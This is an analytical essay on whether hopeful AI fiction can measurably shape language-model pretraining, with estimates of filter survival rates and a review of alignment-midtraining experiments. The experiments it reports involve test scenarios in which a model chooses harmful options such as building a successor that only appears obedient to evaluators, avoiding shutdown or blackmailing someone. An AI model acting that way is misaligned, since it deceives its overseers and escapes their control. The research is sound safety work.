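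FineWeb-Edu's filter selects pages for educational value. Penedo and colleagues had a language model rate 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5, with an emphasis on knowledge at primary and middle school level, and then trained a smaller model to imitate the ratings. They kept pages that scored at least 3. The DCLM filter selects text that resembles conversations written mostly by GPT-4 and text from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. Li and colleagues kept the top 10% of documents.

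Wettig and colleagues compared the two filters on the same corpus, and the filters treat fiction very differently. Creative writing made up 1.9% of the tokens beforehand. Among the pages that the educational filter ranked highest it was 1.3%, and with the DCLM filter it was 5.4%. The researchers kept 30 of the 200 billion tokens each time, or 15%, so the proportion of creative writing that survived was

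- educational filter: 15% × 1.3 ÷ 1.9 ≈ 10%
- DCLM filter: 15% × 5.4 ÷ 1.9 ≈ 43%

These figures are approximate because a small classifier assigned the categories and sometimes gets them wrong. The finished corpora also keep a smaller share of documents than the experiment did. FineWeb-Edu keeps about 9% of FineWeb, and DCLM keeps a tenth of documents. If the filters favored the same kinds of text just as strongly at those settings, about 6% of creative writing would survive in FineWeb-Edu and about 28% in DCLM.

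A widely used filter favours fiction, which is encouraging for the proposal. This is partly luck, because nobody seems to have designed the filter to do so. Olmo 3's quality classifier uses the same kinds of examples as DCLM's, plus more chatbot conversations, so it may favour similar text. About a third of the documents in the Olmo web pool contributed at least some text to the final mix.

Other developers may adjust the mix of page types directly, which could remove far more stories. Wettig and colleagues searched for the mix that would do best on two standard tests, one of general knowledge and one of common sense. The mix they found had 0.3% creative writing. A developer who used it to fill the same 30 billion tokens would discard about 98% of the creative writing in the corpus. The Olmo team also optimised its mix for test performance, but it sorted web pages by topic and not by format,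 so it could not reduce the share of fiction specifically. A story about an AI might count as science and technology, a topic that both quality filters favour.

### The survival rate

Multiplying the steps gives the survival rate.

| Step | Low case | High case | Where the numbers come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawl coverage | 25% | 90% | Low from Epoch's central estimates, high guessed |
| Paywalls and logins | 80% | 100% | Guessed |
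| Formatting filters | 75% | 95% | Low from FineWeb's removal rate, high guessed |
| Duplicate removal | 100% | 100% | Developers keep one copy |
| Quality filter | 10% | 43% | Calculated from Wettig and colleagues |
| **All steps** | **1.5%** | **37%** | |

In the high case, the drive's organisers put every story on an open, well-linked site, and the text then goes through a filter like DCLM's. In the low case, the stories are on an ordinary website and go through an educational filter. The survival rate could be lower still. It would be 0.3% with crawl coverage of 5%, and about 0.4% even with 25% coverage if a developer used the mix with almost no creative writing.

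Multiplying is reasonable here because Wettig and colleagues measured the effect of quality filters on text that had already been through formatting filters and duplicate removal. The result is an average that a single contest would rarely match. If all 100 stories are on one website, a crawler will probably collect most of them or none. In the low case, a contest would keep seven or eight stories if its site is open and in the crawl, and none otherwise. Spreading the stories over many sites would make the outcome more predictable without changing the average.

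On average, 1.5 to 37 stories from the example contest would survive, or 10,000 to 250,000 tokens. For the mass drive, 150 to 3,700 stories would survive, or 1 to 25 million tokens. The next table shows these amounts as natural shares, which assume that a model sees each surviving story once, with no deliberate repetition.

| Text and size of run | Before losses | After losses, low case | After losses, high case |
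|---|---|---|---|
| Example contest, 15 trillion | 0.0000044% | 0.000000067% | 0.0000016% |
| Example contest, 36 trillion | 0.0000019% | 0.000000028% | 0.00000069% |
| Example mass drive, 15 trillion | 0.00044% | 0.0000067% | 0.00016% |
| Example mass drive, 36 trillion | 0.00019% | 0.0000028% | 0.000069% |

In the high case, the mass drive would supply about one token in 600,000 of the medium-sized run. In the low case, the contest would supply one in 3.6 billion of the large run. The unknown size of closed developers' runs matters less than the survival rate. Going from 15 to 36 trillion tokens cuts a share by a factor of only 2.4, while the two survival rates differ by a factor of about 25. An organiser who can't recruit more writers could therefore still gain a lot by choosing an open, well-linked site and keeping it online.

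## How much AI fiction the training data already holds

A contest looks less negligible beside the AI fiction already in the training data than beside a whole training run. Silverbook estimated that stock in a few lines of his grant proposal:

| Step | Words | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A training set | 1 trillion | 1.3 trillion |
| Science fiction in it | 10 billion or fewer | 13 billion |
| Science fiction about AI | 1 billion | 1.3 billion |
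| AI misbehaves (about 70%) | 700 million | 930 million |
| AI behaves well (the rest) | 300 million | 400 million |

All of these figures are guesses. Silverbook hedged them with "maybe", "perhaps" and "guesstimate", put a question mark after the billion, and cited no source. The steps are multiplied together, so an error in one changes the final estimate by the same factor. If there is really only a tenth as much science fiction as he supposed, his estimate for AI fiction is ten times too high.

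The trillion-word figure is the easiest to check, and it is low, at less than a tenth of a medium-sized training run of 15 trillion tokens. Checking the other steps requires evidence about what the training text contains.

### Fiction on the web

Creative writing made up 1.9% of the tokens in the cleaned web corpus that Wettig and colleagues sorted by type of page. At that share, a trillion-word corpus would contain 19 billion words of creative writing. Silverbook's 10 billion words of science fiction would be more than half of that, which can't be right for web text, because the category covers short stories and novels of every genre, as well as poems and song lyrics.

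The researchers did not separate science fiction from other creative writing. Their topic labels don't isolate it either, because they labeled each story by its subject, so one about a robot surgeon might count as health. The 1.9% is also uncertain. Their small classifier's labels matched those of a much larger model on 91.8% of the pages where the larger model was confident, and on only 80.5% in the category with the lowest agreement. If the classifier mislabeled just 0.5% of all other text as creative writing, about a quarter of the 1.9% would be something else.

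If science fiction is 5% of creative writing and, as Silverbook assumed, a tenth of science fiction is about AI, a trillion words of web text would hold about 95 million words of AI fiction, a tenth of his figure. The 5% is also a guess, but it would have to be above 50% for his figure to be right.

### Books, fan fiction and lists of works

Some developers add collections of books. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (Roland and So, 2026) cites an investigation by Alex Reisner in *The Atlantic*, which found about 170,000 books in the training set of LLaMA, a Meta model. About a third of them, or 57,000, were fiction. At 100,000 words each, these would hold 5.7 billion words across all genres, less than Silverbook's allowance for science fiction alone. An older collection, BookCorpus, had about 7,000 novels, or 0.7 billion words at the same length. Developers who do not publish their data may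 well have more books.

Fan fiction could be a much larger source. At an average of 5,000 words each, the works on Archive of Our Own total 89 billion words. If 1% of those words were in stories about an AI, that would be 890 million words, nearly as many as Silverbook's billion. If only 0.1% were, it would be 89 million. The archive's published totals do not count stories with AI characters separately, and it is unclear how much of the archive reaches training corpora.

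Lists of titles give another rough check. Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025), in *SciFi-Benchmark*, asked a language model to list science fiction in which a robot or AI makes an ethical or unethical decision. They ended up with 824 works, of which 95 are scientific books and 729 are films, television series or novels. If each of the 729 were a 100,000-word novel, they would total about 73 million words, and many are films or series with far less text. To reach a billion words, the training data would also need about 9,300 lesser-known novels of that length, or 185,000 stories of 5,000 words.

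That is possible, since a model asked to list titles will mostly produce famous ones. Finn writes that AI models were trained on "thousands" of stories, novels and scripts about AI, but he doesn't count them. If there were 5,000 works, half of them novels and half short stories, they would total about 260 million words. A full bibliography of science fiction would improve on these guesses, but it would count titles, not words, and many of the works may never have been online.

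### Why the total does not grow with the corpus

There is no sign that enough AI fiction exists to make up 0.1% of a modern training run, the share Silverbook used in his estimate. At that share, 15 trillion tokens would contain 11 billion words of AI fiction, and 36 trillion would contain 27 billion. The smaller figure would require 2.25 million stories of 5,000 words, the equivalent of one in every eight works on Archive of Our Own.

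The stock of AI fiction is limited by what people have written, and a larger corpus mostly grows in other ways, including through computer code, mathematics, text in other languages and repetition. FineWeb's 20 trillion tokens contained only about 4 trillion tokens of distinct text, so the average passage appeared about five times. These copies add no new stories, and they increase the amount of all other text along with the amount of AI fiction.

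Newer web pages also differ from older ones. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, examined 5.1 million pages crawled between 2019 and 2026 and corrected for errors in the software that detects AI text. They estimate that AI had written or edited text on about 24% of crawlable pages by August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. Since early 2025 the figure has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year. This new text could contain more or less fiction about AI than the older web did, so a fraction guessed for an older corpus is weak evidence about a newer one.

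### A low, middle and high estimate

A better method is to estimate the amount of distinct text first and count copies separately. FineWeb has 4 trillion tokens of distinct text, or about 3 trillion words. If 1.9% of that is creative writing, as in the corpus of Wettig and colleagues, the web supplies 57 billion words of creative writing. Adding a book collection like LLaMA's brings the total to about 63 billion.

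| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing and fiction books | 63 billion words | 63 billion words | 63 billion words |
| Part that is science fiction | 2% | 5% | 15% |
| Part of science fiction about AI | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| **AI fiction in words** | **63 million** | **310 million** | **1.9 billion** |
| AI fiction in tokens | 84 million | 420 million | 2.5 billion |

Only the first row uses measurements, and it still assumes a length for the books. The two percentages are guesses, and they account for the entire thirtyfold difference between the low and high estimates. Silverbook's estimate of a billion is within that range but about three times the middle estimate. He seems to have come fairly close because he used too small a corpus and too large a proportion of science fiction, and the two errors partly cancel.

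By the middle estimate, one copy of existing AI fiction would make up 0.0028% of the text in a 15-trillion-token training run. Five copies would make up about 0.014%.

### How often the AI misbehaves

Even less evidence supports Silverbook's 70%. The nearest thing to a measurement comes from Sermanet and colleagues, who tested how well fictional machines' decisions match human values. A language model wrote 51 questions about critical moments in six works. Each question had several possible actions, and three people judged which were desirable. They approved of only 21.2% of the decisions the fictional machines had made.

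Taken at face value, this means that fictional AIs misbehave 79% of the time, close to Silverbook's guess, but the sample is tiny. If each question supplied at most one decision, the percentage would fit 7 good decisions out of 33. The six works include *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, whose machines are famous for killing people, and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which is nonfiction. The model also wrote the questions from memory and got some plots wrong. Things are most likely to go wrong at a critical moment in a plot, so even a story with a kind robot could supply several bad decisions.

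The same researchers had a model label the reasons for problematic decisions in 783 works. The most common was misinterpreting instructions, at 14.8%, followed by utilitarian calculation at 14.6% and conflicting goals at 11.9%. Self-preservation accounted for 5.1% and strategic advantage for 0.3%. If these labels are roughly right, many more fictional AIs do harm through bad judgement than through plotting. Silverbook's 70% includes both robots that misunderstand orders and robots that plan takeovers, although a model may not learn the same thing from each.

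Research on how people respond to AI stories gives a similar impression but no percentage. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) reports that Cave and colleagues found common English-language narratives about AI tend towards utopian or dystopian extremes. They presented eight of these narratives to people in the UK, and most of the narratives caused more concern than excitement. These responses measure people's feelings, but not how many words of each kind have been written.

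The AI might behave badly in 55% to 85% of AI fiction. One reason to estimate a lower share than the famous films suggest is that fan fiction writers usually choose characters they love. Many stories also don't count as either good or bad portrayals, since the AI may be a minor character or behave well in one chapter and badly in the next.

### An outer bound from a blocklist

The number of tokens that could possibly be AI fiction has a firmer upper limit. To train a model on text with little mention of AI, Tice and colleagues built a blocklist that flagged 9.30% of their pretraining data, about 46.5 billion of 500 billion tokens. It flagged 7.88% of their midtraining data. (The token counts they give for midtraining imply a slightly smaller cut, 3.4 billion of 50 billion, or 6.8%.)

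The list was designed to miss as little as possible. It had to catch all 230 documents in a hand-labelled set that showed AIs or other intelligent non-humans in conflict with people, while flagging less than 10% of the training text. A document is removed if it contains any of 221 terms, including "Skynet", "OpenAI" and "transformer", or if it mentions an intelligent entity such as a robot and has a word like "kills" or "dangerous" anywhere in the text.

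Such rules flag many documents that are not fiction. Technical terms such as "machine learning" and "neural networks" were among the most common triggers. The flagged documents include a news report on a public meeting about military AI and a podcast transcript that is mostly an advertisement for a networking course. A long story about a robot, even a kind one, would probably contain at least one of the negative words on the list and be flagged, though a short and very gentle story might not be.

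AI fiction is 0.1% of the training text by Silverbook's figures, or 500 million of the 500 billion tokens. That is about 1% of the text the blocklist flagged. The actual proportion could easily be lower. The pretraining text came from the DCLM corpus, and creative writing was 5.4% of the text that Wettig and colleagues selected with that corpus's filter. At that rate, the 500 billion tokens would include 27 billion tokens of creative writing of all kinds, which is a tighter upper limit on AI fiction than the 46.5 billion tokens the blocklist flagged. Applying the percentages from the three estimates above to the 27 billion gives 27 million, 135 million and 810 million tokens of AI fiction, or 0.06%, 0.3% and 1.7% of the flagged text.

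### The balance between hopeful and doom fiction

If the total is *T* words and a fraction *h* of it is hopeful, adding *x* words of hopeful fiction changes the hopeful portion to

(*hT* + *x*) ÷ (*T* + *x*)

By Silverbook's numbers, *T* is 1 billion words and *h* is 30%. The example contest adds half a million words, which raises the hopeful portion to 30.03% (300.5 million ÷ 1,000.5 million). The example mass drive adds 50 million words and raises it to 33%. Doubling all existing hopeful fiction, which Silverbook wanted to do by machine, would add 300 million words but raise the portion only to 46%, because the new stories also increase the total.

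Parity would need 400 million more words. That is eight mass drives, or 800 contests, or 80,000 stories of 5,000 words.

These results depend heavily on how much AI fiction the training data already holds. The table keeps the 70 to 30 split and assumes that every new story reaches the training data.

| Existing AI fiction | After the contest | After the mass drive | Words needed for parity |
|---|---|---|---|
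| 63 million words (low) | 30.55% | 61% | 25 million |
| 310 million (middle) | 30.11% | 40% | 124 million |
| 1 billion (Silverbook) | 30.03% | 33% | 400 million |
| 1.9 billion (high) | 30.02% | 32% | 760 million |

The contest barely changes the balance in any row. The mass drive changes it much more. If the low estimate is right, one drive would make hopeful stories the majority, and in the middle case two and a half drives would bring parity. The number of words needed also depends on how many of the existing stories are bad. With a total of a billion words, parity takes 100 million more hopeful words if 55% of existing stories are bad, and 700 million if 85% are.

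The existing stock is already in a corpus, but new stories still have to reach one. At the survival rates of 1.5% to 37% estimated earlier, people would have to write between 1.1 billion and 27 billion words for 400 million to reach a corpus. Even the lower figure is about 216,000 stories, a tenth of the works that Archive of Our Own gains in a year. With the middle estimate of the stock, the lower figure would be about 67,000 stories.

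### Whether fiction is the right thing to balance

Most writing about AI is not fiction, and models learn how AIs behave from that writing too, so parity within fiction is not a convincing goal. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) draws on 530,445 English-language newspaper articles from 2018 to mid-2024 that mention AI or a related term. At an assumed 700 words each, they total about 370 million words, more than all the hopeful fiction in Silverbook's estimate. The search terms were broad, including "big data" and "autonomous vehicle", but the collection leaves out blogs, forums, research papers and company websites.

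If the blocklist flagged the same proportion of a 15-trillion-token run, it would flag about 1.4 trillion tokens. The mass drive's 67 million would be 0.005% of that. Perhaps only a tenth of the flagged text is really about AI, in which case the drive would be 0.05% of it. On Silverbook's figures, the drive would be 5% of AI fiction, a share a hundred times larger. Choosing whether to balance all text about AI or only the fiction therefore makes more difference than any plausible number of extra writers.

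The tone of non-fiction is different as well. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* cites an analysis of *New York Times* articles and related material that found more optimism than pessimism about AI over time. The finding predates ChatGPT, and recent coverage may be gloomier. Optimistic coverage also doesn't necessarily show an AI behaving well. An article praising software that detects cancer may teach a model little about what an AI would do if it could avoid being shut down. Tice and colleagues call natural examples of well-behaved AI "rare" in the documents they labelled by hand, although they chose many of those documents for their science-fiction terms or took them from writing on AI safety.

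They did find that removing the flagged text made their models choose harmful actions less often. But they removed the novels, news and technical papers together, so we can't tell from this result which of them mattered.

A token of fiction may have more influence than a token of news, because a story shows an AI making choices, which is close to what a model does when it plays an AI. Finn describes an Anthropic report that its model Claude, in unfamiliar test scenarios, sometimes treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and falls back on what it learned in pretraining about how AIs act. If that is the usual mechanism, fiction should be given far more weight than its share of the flagged text, which is 1% or less.

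Text in which an AI speaks also seems to be scarce. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) counts phrases such as "the chatbot said" and "the AI responded" in two open pretraining corpora, with 1,415 in Dolma and 138 in the Pile. If each of the 100 stories in the example contest used such phrases ten times, the contest would add 1,000, about 70% of Dolma's count. This comparison overstates the contest's relative size, because most fictional machines have names and a search for these phrases would miss them. The paper also finds that "I am an AI" occurs less than once per billion tokens in the pretraining corpora but more than 500 times per billion in two post-training collections. A model may therefore learn to speak as an AI mostly from post-training, whatever the stories are like.

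A count of fiction probably understates how much of the training data repeats the idea of a murderous machine, because it leaves out what people write about the stories. A language model learns about a film like *The Terminator* mostly from reviews, plot summaries, jokes and news articles that mention Skynet, which together may contain far more words than the script. Hopeful stories could spread the same way if they became famous, but a contest entry that nobody discusses adds only its own 5,000 words.

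## Experiments with about one percent of training text

To measure how much a story influences a model, researchers have to train models that differ only in their training text about AI and compare how they behave, because token counts don't measure influence. Tice and colleagues at Geodesic Research, an AI safety group, did this in the study that comes closest to testing the proposal.

They trained their models from scratch, with 6.9 billion parameters each. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the largest commercial models have orders of magnitude more of them. The main comparison is between four models:

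- an unfiltered model, which read ordinary training text
- a filtered model, for which the team replaced the text flagged by its AI blocklist with other text
- a model that read ordinary text plus machine-written documents in which AIs do harm
- a model that read ordinary text plus machine-written documents in which AIs behave well

The added documents made up about 1% of both pretraining and midtraining, or 5.5 billion tokens in all.

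### The two-choice test

In each test question, the model plays an AI that must choose between two actions. In one example, the AI is designing its successor and can build either one that follows the goals its developers wrote down or one that is loyal to the AI's own goals and only looks obedient to evaluators. The harmful action usually benefits the AI, for example by giving it more resources or a way to avoid being shut down.

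Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, wrote all 4,174 questions from texts about AI safety. It based 2,671 of them on blog posts, essays and podcast transcripts (the article questions) and the other 1,503 on a textbook (the textbook questions). Small models often lean towards one answer because of its position, so the team asked every question in eight versions, using four wordings, each with both orders of the answers.

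Picking at random would give a misalignment rate of 50%. The unfiltered model's rate was 45% on the article questions, so it had hardly any preference for either action, and the good documents did not reform a scheming model. The questions are easy for much stronger models. GPT-5.2 picked the harmful action less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. The test mostly measures what a small model predicts an AI will do when the right answer is fairly obvious.

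### What one percent did

The team had language models write documents for the article questions only. The models wrote an average of 2,815 documents per question, in which an AI faces a similar situation and takes the good action, with its reasons for avoiding the other one. That is about 2 million tokens of good behaviour per question, three times what the example contest would produce in total.

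The table gives misalignment rates before and after post-training. The last column covers models that were also instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Model | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training | The same, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% | 28% |
| Harmful AI documents added | 51% | 40% | 27% | 21% |
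| Good AI documents added | 9% | 6% | 13% | 9% |

Adding good documents helped much more than removing text about AI. One likely reason is that the filtered model was trained on almost no text about AIs in high-stakes situations, while the good documents often show an AI considering the harmful option and rejecting it.

The textbook questions check for memorisation. Nobody wrote documents for them, yet the rate fell from 40% to 6%, so the model had learned more than the answers to particular questions. The check is fairly weak, because a single model wrote both sets of questions in the same format and on similar themes.

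Harmful documents raised the rate by only 6 points on the article questions and not at all on the textbook ones, a smaller effect than good documents had. This asymmetry would favor the proposal, but it seems to depend on when the model reads the documents. When Tice and colleagues gave a model harmful documents only in midtraining, the rate rose to 67%, and when they gave them in an extra stage at the end, it rose to 74%.

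The researchers trained each model only once because each run cost about $35,000. The reported error margins cover different wordings of the questions but not variation between training runs, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

### After post-training

Post-training used about two million example conversations, then pairs of better and worse answers. It narrowed the gap between the unfiltered model and the one with good documents from 36 points to 22. The model with good documents became slightly worse, from 9% to 13%. Tice and colleagues attribute this to the safety examples in post-training, which were mostly about refusing dangerous or toxic requests and had little to do with AIs deceiving people or seeking power.

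Surprisingly, the model trained on harmful documents throughout picked the harmful action 27% of the time after post-training, against 35% for the unfiltered model. This is possibly because bad behaviour is easier to train out of a model that has learned to represent it clearly. When the harmful documents were added late in training, the finished models picked the harmful action about 45% of the time. These results weaken the case for improving AI by discouraging AI-doom fiction, since one of the two ways of adding bad examples made the finished model less harmful.

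The team also tested two finished models from the Allen Institute, with about the same number of parameters. Without any instruction, OLMo 2 picked the harmful action 17% of the time and Olmo 3 15%. With the instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, OLMo 2's rate fell to 8%, slightly below that of the model with 5.5 billion tokens of good documents. The comparison is not controlled, since Olmo 3, for instance, was trained on more than ten times as much text and had a stage of reinforcement learning that Geodesic left out. Still, a developer can get rates this low on the test without adding the Geodesic documents.

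The average score across seven standard benchmarks fell from 49% to 45% when the good documents were present throughout training, and to 47% when they were added only late. Tice and colleagues call this minimal, which seems to understate the drop for the 45% model. It lost 11 points on both a test of everyday physical reasoning and a test of school science. The content of the documents may not be the cause, because the model trained on harmful documents throughout did just as badly on the physical reasoning test. The team had also reshuffled the training text for these models, which alone can change scores.

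### Adding the documents late

The result most relevant to a small supply of stories is about timing. Tice and colleagues trained one model on 500 million tokens of good documents during midtraining only. They trained another on the same documents after midtraining, in an extra stage of 1 billion tokens, half of it ordinary midtraining text. The table shows misalignment rates on the article questions after post-training, without any special instruction.

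| When the model read good documents | Tokens of documents | Share of the stage | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | None | 0% | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Throughout training | 5.5 billion | 1% | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| Midtraining only | 500 million | 1% | 6.0% | 24.2% |
| Extra stage at the end | 500 million | 50% | 0.9% | 15.2% |

The extra stage did nearly as well as spreading the documents throughout training, with one-eleventh as much of this text. When the models were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the difference disappeared, with both at about 9%. In a parallel set of models with filtered training data, the extra stage did better, at 12% against 16% for documents throughout. Gaps of two to four points between single runs are weak evidence that either method is better.

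The two ways of adding the documents late gave quite different results, though. The rate was 24% when the same 500 million tokens were spread through midtraining and 15% when they were packed into the extra stage. In both cases they made up about 0.09% of everything the models had read, so their overall share can't explain the difference. The documents may have worked better in the extra stage because they made up half of what the model was reading, or because they came right before post-training, but the experiment changed both at once and so can't show which mattered.

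There is also weak evidence that fewer than 500 million tokens would be enough. The team saved a copy of each model after every 8.4 billion tokens of midtraining and found that the rates typically reached their final level fairly early in the stage. When documents make up 1% of the training text, a model trains on about 84 million tokens of them between copies, not much more than the example mass drive produces. However, some of these models had already trained on 5 billion tokens of documents in pretraining, and the team ran this test only before post-training.

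The timing result has influenced Geodesic's plans. *Announcing Geodesic Research* says the group is moving away from full pretraining runs because midtraining "can do the job" and lets it work with larger models that others have already pretrained.

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They had a language model comment on about 10% of the documents in a 500-billion-token pretraining run, writing in the first person as an assistant with a written set of values. The comments averaged 53 tokens and made up 0.55% of the text. One model with 3 billion parameters had the comments in its data throughout training, and another had them only in the last stage.

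The model trained on the comments from the start followed the written values better. It also chose the harmful option less often in moral dilemmas unlike anything in the comments. Adding the comments late didn't improve results on these dilemmas. The advantage of starting early was about 4 points in a smaller model trained on 100 billion tokens and 19 in the larger one. Adding the comments late was enough only for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to trick a model into helping with something harmful.

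These results conflict less than they seem to. Minder and colleagues gave both models the same comments, while Geodesic's late models got a small fraction of the documents and still did almost as well as the early ones. With equal doses, early insertion might have worked better there too. The kind of text also differs, because Minder and colleagues' comments are in the voice the assistant later uses. The gains shrank when the post-training conversations did not match that voice.

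Stories crawled from the web will normally be scattered through pretraining, where Minder and colleagues found the most benefit. But their comments came to about 2.7 billion tokens, or forty mass drives. Story writers also have no control over a company's post-training.

### Two collections of stories

The documents in the main experiments were short and directly about AI behaviour. Tice and colleagues also tried adding two collections of machine-written fiction during midtraining.

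For one of them, a language model rewrote public-domain fiction to include a well-behaved AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a happy and steadfast AI companion. This produced 5,219 texts totaling 880.8 million tokens, with an average length of about 127,000 words. These texts are hopeful AI fiction in the ordinary sense, so they are the most direct test of the proposal.

The other collection has 28,872 stories totaling 345.6 million tokens, or about 9,000 words per story. They feature a virtuous being whose name is a new symbol that appears nowhere else in the model's training text. The stories are set in many places and periods, and the being follows a list of principles for good AI conduct. After training, the researchers told the model that it was one of these beings. This was meant to give the model a character with only good associations and avoid the bad reputation of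 the word "AI".

Neither collection lowered the misalignment rate nearly as much as the short documents did, and Tice and colleagues call the results negative. Silverbook, whose Hyperstition project supplied the stories about the special being, has called the result for those stories mildly positive. A model trained on the stories and told it was one of the beings did pick the harmful action less often than the unfiltered model.

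Both descriptions are accurate, because they use different baselines. But a lower rate than the unfiltered model's doesn't show that the stories helped. All the models in the fiction tests had filtered training data, and filtering alone cut the rate from 45% to 31% on the article questions, so their rates could be lower even if the stories had no effect. Evidence that the stories helped would be a lower rate than that of a filtered model given the same instruction but not trained on the stories. Tice and colleagues plot the rates without giving the numbers, and they do not claim such an improvement. "No clear benefit" is probably the fairest summary of the test.

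The amounts need a correction too. The fiction collections are supposed to have made up 1–2% of midtraining. For a stage of 50 billion tokens, the shares are

- rewritten novels: 880.8 million ÷ 50 billion ≈ 1.8%
- stories about the special being: 345.6 million ÷ 50 billion ≈ 0.7%
- short documents: 500 million ÷ 50 billion = 1%

The stories about the special being fall short of the stated range. Silverbook has described the collection as 40,000 stories and half a billion tokens, which would be 1%, so the published count may leave some stories out, or some may have been repeated in training. The gap makes little difference to the conclusion, because the rewritten novels had a larger share than the short documents and still did much worse.

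### Why the stories did worse

One explanation is that fiction contains less information about how an AI should behave. Most of a novel's words describe scenery, plot and other characters, and the AI may be absent for whole chapters. One of the researchers, discussing an earlier version of the study, guessed that the stories about the special being contained "maybe 1/20th" as many direct descriptions as the short documents, according to Tice and colleagues' announcement of the work.

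If that guess is right, the 345.6 million tokens of stories contained as much direct description as 17 million tokens of short documents. The successful midtraining dose was about 29 times larger than that. At the same rate, the example contest would contain about 33,000 tokens of direct description and the mass drive about 3.4 million. Nobody has measured the proportion, and it would vary a lot between stories. For example, a courtroom drama with an AI defendant might be about the AI's conduct on every page.

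This is an argument against long stories more than against fiction. The short documents included science fiction passages and film plot summaries as well as imitation news articles and research papers. One, reproduced in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, outlines a film about an AI that monitors another AI's code and has to choose between deception and truth. The researchers did not report results separately for the fictional documents, so we don't know whether they worked as well as the others.

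A second study suggests that training text works better when it shows behaviour than when it only describes it. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a fictional set of rules. For two of the rules, they replaced documents that showed a model following the rule with the same amount of text describing models that follow it. The training then had less effect on those two rules in both models tested. This is mildly encouraging for fiction, since a story can show an AI making a choice, while an essay might only praise good values.

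Another explanation for the gap is that the short documents resembled the test. Language models wrote them from the article questions themselves, while a story character such as Huckleberry Finn's companion has no reason to think about designing its successor. A commenter on the earlier version, Fabien, found it somewhat surprising that the stories had not worked better and guessed that much of the documents' effect came from their similarity to the questions.

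The personality tests at Geodesic support him to some extent. The good documents made little difference to five broad traits, including openness and agreeableness, although they lowered scores for manipulativeness and psychopathy before post-training. Tice and colleagues concluded that the documents may have a fairly narrow effect.

OpenAI provided stronger evidence in March 2026, when it tested the documents on a model about the size of its o4-mini. It trained one copy on 230,000 of the good documents, about 340 million tokens, with no other text mixed in. It trained a second copy on the same number of harmful documents, and a third on neither. It then trained all three on reasoning, mathematics and code, without any safety training.

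The three copies ranked in the expected order on the Geodesic questions, but the differences were smaller than in the original study, and all three picked the good action much more often than Geodesic's models had. On seven tests based on conversations, the copy that read good documents and the copy that read harmful ones usually scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the copy that had read neither. The copy that read good documents did better on a test of whether the model would blackmail someone, and the copy that read harmful documents did better on a test of concern for human well-being. The three copies' average scores did not differ significantly on longer tasks that the model had to carry out by itself.

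So the benefit faded as the tests became less like the documents. OpenAI suggests that reading about AI safety may have made the subject more prominent to the model, however the AIs in the documents behaved. If so, an AI-doom story could do as much good as a hopeful one. The company also says that 340 million tokens may have been too few, and it tested only one kind of document.

The third explanation is that the models were too small to apply a lesson from a novel set on a river raft to an AI in a data centre. Tice and colleagues raise this possibility but could not test it. Baines and colleagues found that a model with 4 billion parameters behaved the same whatever documents they trained it on, up to 50 million tokens, while models with 12 billion or more changed. Size therefore matters for this kind of training, but their documents were not novels.

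I think writers shouldn't aim for resemblance to the test, but it is hard to separate from the density of the text. A clean experiment would present the same situations both as short documents and as long stories, and train a large model on equal amounts of each. Tice and colleagues say such a comparison would be useful. Until someone runs it, a contest organiser would do better to ask for short scenes in which an AI faces a real temptation and gives its reasons for turning it down. The documents OpenAI used averaged about 1,100 words, so the example contest's 500,000 words would make about 450 pieces of that length.

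### How well the effect lasts

Companies often go on training a finished model to improve its skills. Tice and colleagues imitated this with 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming, and misalignment rates stayed roughly where post-training had left them. In the earlier version of the study, which used about 120 million tokens of similar material, the unfiltered model and the one trained with harmful documents went most of the way back to their misalignment rates before post-training. The newer result better supports the idea that the effect lasts, but it removes an argument for pretraining, which was that good behavior learned early would return when later safety training wore off.

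The researchers fine-tuned their four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations. All four, even the one that had read 5.5 billion tokens about well-behaved AIs, then started giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

Baines and colleagues found that much less text can be enough. They invented a shipping business in which an AI decides which ship to send on a trading run. They trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then trained every model on example decisions in which the charter and the profit motive led to the same choice. In tests where the two conflicted, a model with about 110 billion parameters trained on 190 million tokens about the charter followed it 90% of the time.

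Repeating the training with 164 of the 8,192 examples changed to favour profit over the charter lowered the rate from 90% to 13%. Those 164 examples contained fewer than 100,000 tokens. In conversation, the model's answers still showed knowledge of the charter and a stated preference for following rules over making a profit, so someone who only talked to it would not have noticed the difference.

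Reinforcement learning also weakened the effect. Reading about the charter made a smaller model 34 points more likely to follow it when the model was trained on example decisions, but only 8 points more likely when it was rewarded for correct decisions and wrote no reasoning. Models that did write out their reasoning sometimes quoted the charter and still chose the profitable ship.

This is close to Hubinger's argument that post-training overwhelms whatever came before it. The setting is artificial, and ideas about AI that appear in millions of documents may be harder to override than the rules of an imaginary shipping firm. But if 164 examples can override 190 million tokens, a company's choice of post-training data will probably matter more than anything volunteers write.

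Geodesic's later work combines documents with a new name for a character, as the stories about the special being did. Young describes how the researchers midtrained Nemotron, a 120-billion-parameter model, on documents about AIs that can misbehave in a specially named "quarantine" mode and behave well the rest of the time. They report that they could then largely confine bad behaviour learned in training to that mode. The documents were again machine-written, so the long stories remain untested on a model of that size.

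## Small doses given late in training

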